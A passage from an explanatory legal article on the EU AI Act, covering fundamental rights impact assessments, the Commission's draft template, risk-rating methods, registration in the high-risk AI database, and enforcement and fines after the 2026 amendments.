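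Until July 2026, Article 27(4) provided that where a DPIA already met some of the FRIA obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. This suggested a second document that filled the gaps in the first, but did not make clear how much of the DPIA the deployer had to repeat. Under the new wording, the deployer may cross-refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or include them in the FRIA. Police forces can do the same with the DPIA they carry out under the directive on law enforcement data.

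The change saves drafting time, but the FRIA must still cover all six elements. If the city's DPIA already describes the applicants and the data, the FRIA can refer to those pages, but the city must still write the part on complaints about wrong recommendations if the DPIA doesn't cover them. Copying the relevant text into the FRIA is probably safer than referring to it, because the market surveillance authority may not have the DPIA.

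Some organisations will prefer a single document for both assessments. In dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, the organisation describes the project, the AI system and those involved once, and then determines whether each assessment is necessary. The template has a section on the opinion of the people whose data the organisation will process. It is 64 pages long, so a combined assessment isn't necessarily short.

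### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template that Article 27(5) requires. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions for the deployer on each element. An accompanying draft explanatory notice gives guidance on who must do a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. Both documents are therefore relevant to the commercial landlord above.

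The consultation is open until 15 January 2027. The Commission plans to publish the final template as an automated tool on its online information platform for the Act.

In April 2025, ENNHRI asked for a public consultation on the questionnaire and for fuller guidelines alongside it, as the Commission had done for the Act's banned practices. The Commission has now opened a consultation, and the explanatory notice partly meets the request for guidelines.

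The AI Office is also recruiting deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. They had until 4 December 2026 to express interest. If too many apply, the AI Office may choose among them to balance uses, types and sizes of organisation, and member states. The trial has no results yet. It should show whether deployers can answer the questions, but volunteers are likely to be better prepared than the average local authority.

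Gill-Pedro, writing before the draft came out, described the template as a tool to help deployers, not a standard they must follow to show compliance. The Commission says deployers will need to use the template, and the Commission is right, because Article 27(3) requires them to submit it completed. But Gill-Pedro is right that completing it doesn't prove compliance. A city that answers every question but overlooks applicants with irregular incomes has still done a poor assessment.

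### Methods for rating the risks

Article 27 requires the city to identify specific risks but doesn't explain how to decide which are serious. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has done much of the work on this. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements of a model template. A later guide, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), turns the approach into a method for EU-funded research projects. The guide is expert advice, not official EU guidance, although Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

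The method begins with planning, scoping and identifying the risks, then moves to analysing and managing them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the assessor rates likelihood and severity separately for each right, on four-level scales. The method does not use numerical scores or average across rights.

The ban on averaging matters because low ratings can hide a very high one. Suppose the city instead scored the impact on each right from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), and gave non-discrimination a 4 and three other rights a 1 each. The average would be 1.75, which makes the system look fairly harmless. But a small effect on freedom of expression doesn't make up for applicants losing their homes because of a biased recommendation. If the city keeps the ratings separate, it has to deal with the very high one.

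Ratings are still subjective when they use words instead of numbers. Two officials could disagree about whether a 9% error rate makes the likelihood medium or high. Mantelero's guide provides one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the reviewers who check their work, and a city could sensibly copy this arrangement.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a free program for Windows, macOS and Linux. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). The program would suit a small municipality that has a data protection officer but no human rights specialist.

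ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have a broader aim in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*. The guide takes public authorities through an assessment in five phases and includes a questionnaire. It draws on international and regional human rights standards as well as the AI Act. A city could use the guide to organise the work and Mantelero's scales to rate the risks.

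Other researchers want to standardise the process further. According to Gill-Pedro, Bertaina and colleagues propose a quantitative matrix as a common tool for all deployers, and Gatt and colleagues propose automating the assessment entirely. He considers common standards dangerous because they could turn a political decision about whether to use AI into a technical routine. Mantelero, whom he quotes, also doubts that standards can capture how much the effects of AI on rights vary. Full automation seems unsuitable because the serious risks often depend on local facts that no one has yet written down. A shared format is easier to defend because an authority that receives hundreds of FRIAs needs some way to compare them.

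Apparently no one has published a trial in which separate teams apply one of these methods to the same system, so it is unclear how much the result depends on who does the assessment.

### Is the duty too narrow, or too weak?

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the FRIA's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The scope is hard to defend from the point of view of the people affected, because someone wrongly rejected by a large private employer's software loses as much as someone wrongly rejected by a city's.

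One reply is that states have the primary duty to protect human rights, which Gill-Pedro gives as a reason for the focus on public bodies. Another is that Parliament's version would have been disproportionate. It would have covered a company with ten employees that buys a standard CV tool, and a private employer that ranks applicants already has the general duties of a deployer, must obey discrimination law and will usually need a DPIA. These replies are fairly convincing for small companies but weaker for large ones, which could afford a FRIA. Rejected applicants also seldom have the evidence to bring a discrimination claim. Exempting small companies would have answered much of the objection about cost.

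CECU also wants people outside the deploying organisation to take an active part in FRIAs. Article 27 doesn't require this. Under Recital 96, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, especially in the public sector. The case for leaving this optional is that consultation takes time and many systems are routine. But a city that does a DPIA must already seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate, so it could ask about both assessments at once. For the benefit system, meeting a tenants' association might be the easiest way to learn that people with several part-time jobs can't produce the payslips the software requires.

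The 2026 amendments made the FRIA simpler without adding a duty to consult. Sirpa Rautio, the director of FRA, welcomed simplification in general, but "not at the expense of fundamental rights, particularly in high-risk areas". She was presenting a report that FRA had finished before the Commission proposed the amendments, so she was not judging them. The new rule on cross-references seems harmless to fundamental rights, since it leaves all six elements of the FRIA in place.

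The most serious gap is that Article 27 doesn't expressly require a deployer to abandon a use it finds harmful. The city could record that its system will wrongly recommend refusing 180 people with irregular incomes, describe its complaints procedure, notify the authority and then go ahead.

Other laws limit this. If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain, the city must consult the data protection authority, which can prohibit the processing. As a deployer, the city must also suspend a system that may endanger fundamental rights. National courts can overturn unlawful refusals, but usually only after someone has lost the benefit and had the means to sue.

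Gill-Pedro emphasises that the city is free to refuse a system. He argues that the Act sets both a minimum and a maximum for what member states can demand of providers, but only a minimum for the FRIA. A public authority could assess a spam filter, which is not high-risk, because it fears losing emails from people in a mental health crisis. It could also decline to buy a system that meets every requirement of the Act. He compares such decisions to national rules on shop opening hours, which may reduce sales but are generally allowed under EU law if they treat domestic and foreign goods equally. On this view, a vendor could not use EU law to challenge the city's refusal.

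The argument is persuasive for a single authority deciding what to buy, since no one has a right to be its supplier. It is weaker for a national rule that restricts a whole class of systems, because Recital 1 of the Act rules out national restrictions on the use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Gill-Pedro accepts that coordinated refusals might be treated differently if they divided the market or protected domestic companies. The Court of Justice has not decided the question. The freedom to refuse helps claimants only if the city uses it, which is least likely when the system is supposed to save money.

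## What must be registered in the EU database, and who enforces these duties?

A city that completes a FRIA must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but its residents will normally see only the summary that the city enters in a public database. Article 71 requires the Commission to run this database. It covers the uses listed in Annex III but not systems that are high-risk only because of Annex I, such as an AI-controlled infusion pump.

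### Who registers, and what they enter

Article 49 requires registration from three groups, and Annex VIII lists what each must enter.

| Who registers | Main contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Provider of an Annex III system | Contact details, name and purpose of the system, short description of its data and operating logic, whether it is still on the market, countries where it is available, declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
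| Provider that considers its Annex III system exempt under Article 6(3) | Contact details, name and purpose of the system, the condition for exemption it relies on, whether the system is still on the market |
| Public authority that uses an Annex III system, or anyone acting on its behalf | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summary of the FRIA's findings, summary of any DPIA |

Providers must register before they sell a high-risk system or put it into service, and public authorities must register before they use one. If an authority finds that the provider has not registered the system, Article 26(8) forbids the authority to use it. Providers that want public customers therefore have a commercial reason to register.

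Most of this information is public. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a journalist could list every public authority that uses a particular product. The instructions for use may be the most informative document, because they must state the system's accuracy and limitations. A resident whose city uses the benefits software might learn from the instructions that it makes more errors for people with irregular incomes, even if the city's summary leaves this out.

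### Police, borders and infrastructure

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Their entries are also shorter, because the provider leaves out the operating logic and the instructions for use, and a police force leaves out the summaries of its FRIA and DPIA. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original list of required information and marks the items that do not apply to these systems.

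Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a description of how software detects forged travel documents could help forgers. But it also covers facts that would not help anyone evade a check, such as whether a police force uses a risk-scoring system.

Providers of AI safety components for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply or road traffic, register them at national level. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database tell providers to contact their national authorities. Article 49 doesn't require the national registers to be public, so what people can find out may depend on where they live.

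### The dispute over exempted systems

A provider that decides its Annex III system poses no significant risk avoids the high-risk duties, and no authority has to approve this decision in advance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), which requires these providers to register. It said the change would reduce the burden for systems that perform tasks "not considered high-risk".

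*A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. *AI Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, describes a letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed the deletion.

The argument for deletion was that the provider would still have to document its assessment and show it to an authority on request. But an authority can't request the assessment of a system it doesn't know exists. This objection seems decisive, because the providers most likely to misjudge their own systems would also have been the hardest to find.

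The opponents got their main demand when the provisional deal of May 2026 restored the duty, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted two points from Section B of Annex VIII: point 7, which required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9, which required a list of the member states where it was available.

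Suppose a vendor registers a tool that "organises" job applications and relies on the condition for narrow procedural tasks. Under the old list, the vendor would have had to explain why the condition applied, perhaps by saying that the tool only sorts applications by date and job reference. A trade union that knew the tool also moved experienced candidates to the top could have challenged that explanation. Now the vendor only has to name the condition, so the union has much less to check. The union also can't tell from the entry whether the tool is on sale in its country.

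The legislature's reason, given in Recital 22 of the 2026 regulation, is that registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. The recital also notes that authorities can still request the full assessment. The public has no such right, so this answers the concern about authorities but not the one about the public. The saving also looks small, since a provider that has already written the assessment could summarise it in a few sentences.

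### What the public learns about FRIAs

The Act requires only public authorities and those acting for them to publish a summary of a FRIA's findings, and only in the database. It sets no minimum length for the summary, so a city could describe the 180 wrong recommendations it expects for people with irregular incomes, or write only that it has identified risks and taken measures. Residents may be able to get the full assessment under national freedom of information law.

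Private banks and insurers that must do a FRIA don't have to register their use of the system. Under a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, deployers other than public authorities may register voluntarily. A bank that builds its own scoring system must register it as the provider, but doesn't have to include the FRIA. A bank that buys the system need not appear in the database, so a customer who is refused a loan may be unable to find out there which software the bank used.

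Private companies and charities that provide public services must register and publish a summary if they act on behalf of a public authority. A charity that runs shelters under contract to a city may be doing so. A private school that provides education in its own right probably isn't, though it may still have to do a FRIA.

### When registration starts

The 2026 amendments left it unclear when the duty to register begins. They postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the registration duty in Article 49 is in Section 5, to which the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, notes that companies may therefore have had to register since August.

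The better reading is that no one has to register before 2 December 2027. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems and to those exempted under Article 6(3), but the rules for classifying them are in Article 6, which is part of the postponed Section 1. A provider of a high-risk system must also upload its declaration of conformity, which it can hardly draw up for requirements that don't yet apply. The other reading has some support, because the legislature could easily have postponed Article 49 too but didn't.

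The Commission seems to assume the later date, although it has apparently not published a legal interpretation of Article 49. Its general *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the obligations for Annex III systems and lists registration among the provider's duties.

Companies don't yet have a working database to register in. Henning reports that the Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027. A trial version was online in August 2026. The home page of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it the official database but carries the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". The entries look like test data, so they are not evidence of what any authority really uses. One of the 23 systems in the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* list comes from a provider called "High Risk Test CY", and the European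 Commission's *Deployments* list shows a Stockholm border agency using an "AI Agriculture Monitor".

The real database will probably also have few entries at first, because operators do not have to register older systems while Article 111(2) protects them.

### National authorities and the AI Office

In most cases a national market surveillance authority enforces the duties of providers and deployers. For a bank's credit scoring, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, and for police and border systems it is usually a data protection authority. If a provider has not registered a high-risk system, the authority must order the provider to register it and can restrict or withdraw the system if the provider refuses.

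Since the 2026 amendments, Article 75 has given the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

- Systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system.
- Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

As exceptions to the rule on general-purpose models, national authorities remain responsible for overseeing systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

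According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the change is meant to make supervision more coherent, because the Commission is already solely responsible for the models themselves. One specialised office may also be better able than 27 countries' authorities to examine a system that a large company sells across the EU. But the AI Office will need enough staff, and the regulation's requirement of "adequate resources" is subject to the normal budget procedure.

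The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Suppose a vendor builds a chatbot on its own model and doesn't rule out its use in recruitment, which makes the chatbot high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The AI Office supervises the vendor, but a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants.

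If the national authority finds that the rankings disadvantage women and suspects a fault in the chatbot, it can't investigate the vendor and must instead send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In the meantime, the authority can presumably order the employer to stop using the chatbot, but other employers may continue using it.

The supervisor changes if the vendor has ruled out using the chatbot for recruitment and the employer builds its own ranking tool on it. The employer is then the tool's provider, and the national authority supervises the tool because a different company developed the model.

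The AI Office can inspect the premises of the companies it supervises, demand access to their systems and make their commitments to comply legally binding. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the names of the companies.

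### Equality bodies and complaints

Article 77 gives equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documentation created under the Act, where they need it for their work. Originally, they could ask a company directly but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended article, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on "without undue delay".

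EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists this among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate. The legislature presented it as a way to strengthen cooperation, and the recitals state that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. Equality bodies will therefore lose little in countries that give them strong investigative powers. Elsewhere, they now depend on another authority, which may have different priorities. The new route could also help small equality bodies, because the market surveillance authority may know better which technical documents to ask for.

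If the documents don't show whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. This power might be the most useful one in a discrimination case, since bias in ranking software can be hard to detect from the provider's documents.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected, so a consumer group could complain about a doubtful exemption it found in the database. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR, which lets them go to court if the data protection authority doesn't handle their complaint or report on it within three months.

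### What the fines cover

Under Article 99(4), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* shows. For using a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The 2026 amendments extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up, except for banned practices. The maximum under Article 99(4) for a company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million.

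Article 99(4) sets fines for breaches of the main duties of providers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and deployers. In 2026 the legislature added the duties in Article 25(2) and (4). A vendor that wrongly withholds test access from a new provider can now be fined, and so can a provider that has no written agreement with a supplier. But the addition refers to "providers and operators", and a company that only supplies a tool or a data-labelling service may be neither. On a literal reading, only the provider that bought the service might be fined for a missing agreement.

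The list in Article 99(4) also omits the duty to register an exempted system under Article 49(2). It includes Article 16, which requires providers to register high-risk systems but doesn't mention Article 49(2). A provider that doesn't register an exempted system therefore risks only the penalty set by national law, unless it deliberately misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. In that case, Article 80 makes it liable to fines under Article 99.

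### If a public body skips its FRIA

Article 99(4) also omits the FRIA. It lists deployers' duties under Article 26, but the FRIA is a separate duty under Article 27, and the legislature didn't add it in 2026. Skipping a required FRIA is still illegal, and Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement by an operator, which includes deployers. These penalties can include warnings and other non-monetary measures, so a bank that skips its FRIA could face a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

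Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public body may face no fine at all. Under a similar rule in the GDPR, Germany generally exempts public authorities from fines, while Ireland allows fines of up to €1 million.

This dependence on national law has two exceptions. First, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from Article 99(4), though it will supervise few of the organisations that must do a FRIA. Second, the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act against EU institutions and agencies. *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* gives a maximum fine of €750,000 for their breaches other than banned practices, which probably include failing to do a FRIA. An EU agency could therefore be fined for an omission that carries no fine for a city.

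Even without a fine, the national authority can probably order the city to carry out the FRIA. The city would also have no FRIA summary to enter in the database. Leaving that part of its entry blank would breach its registration duty under Article 26(8), which Article 99(4) does cover. But under Article 99(8), whether the city can be fined for the blank entry also depends on national law.
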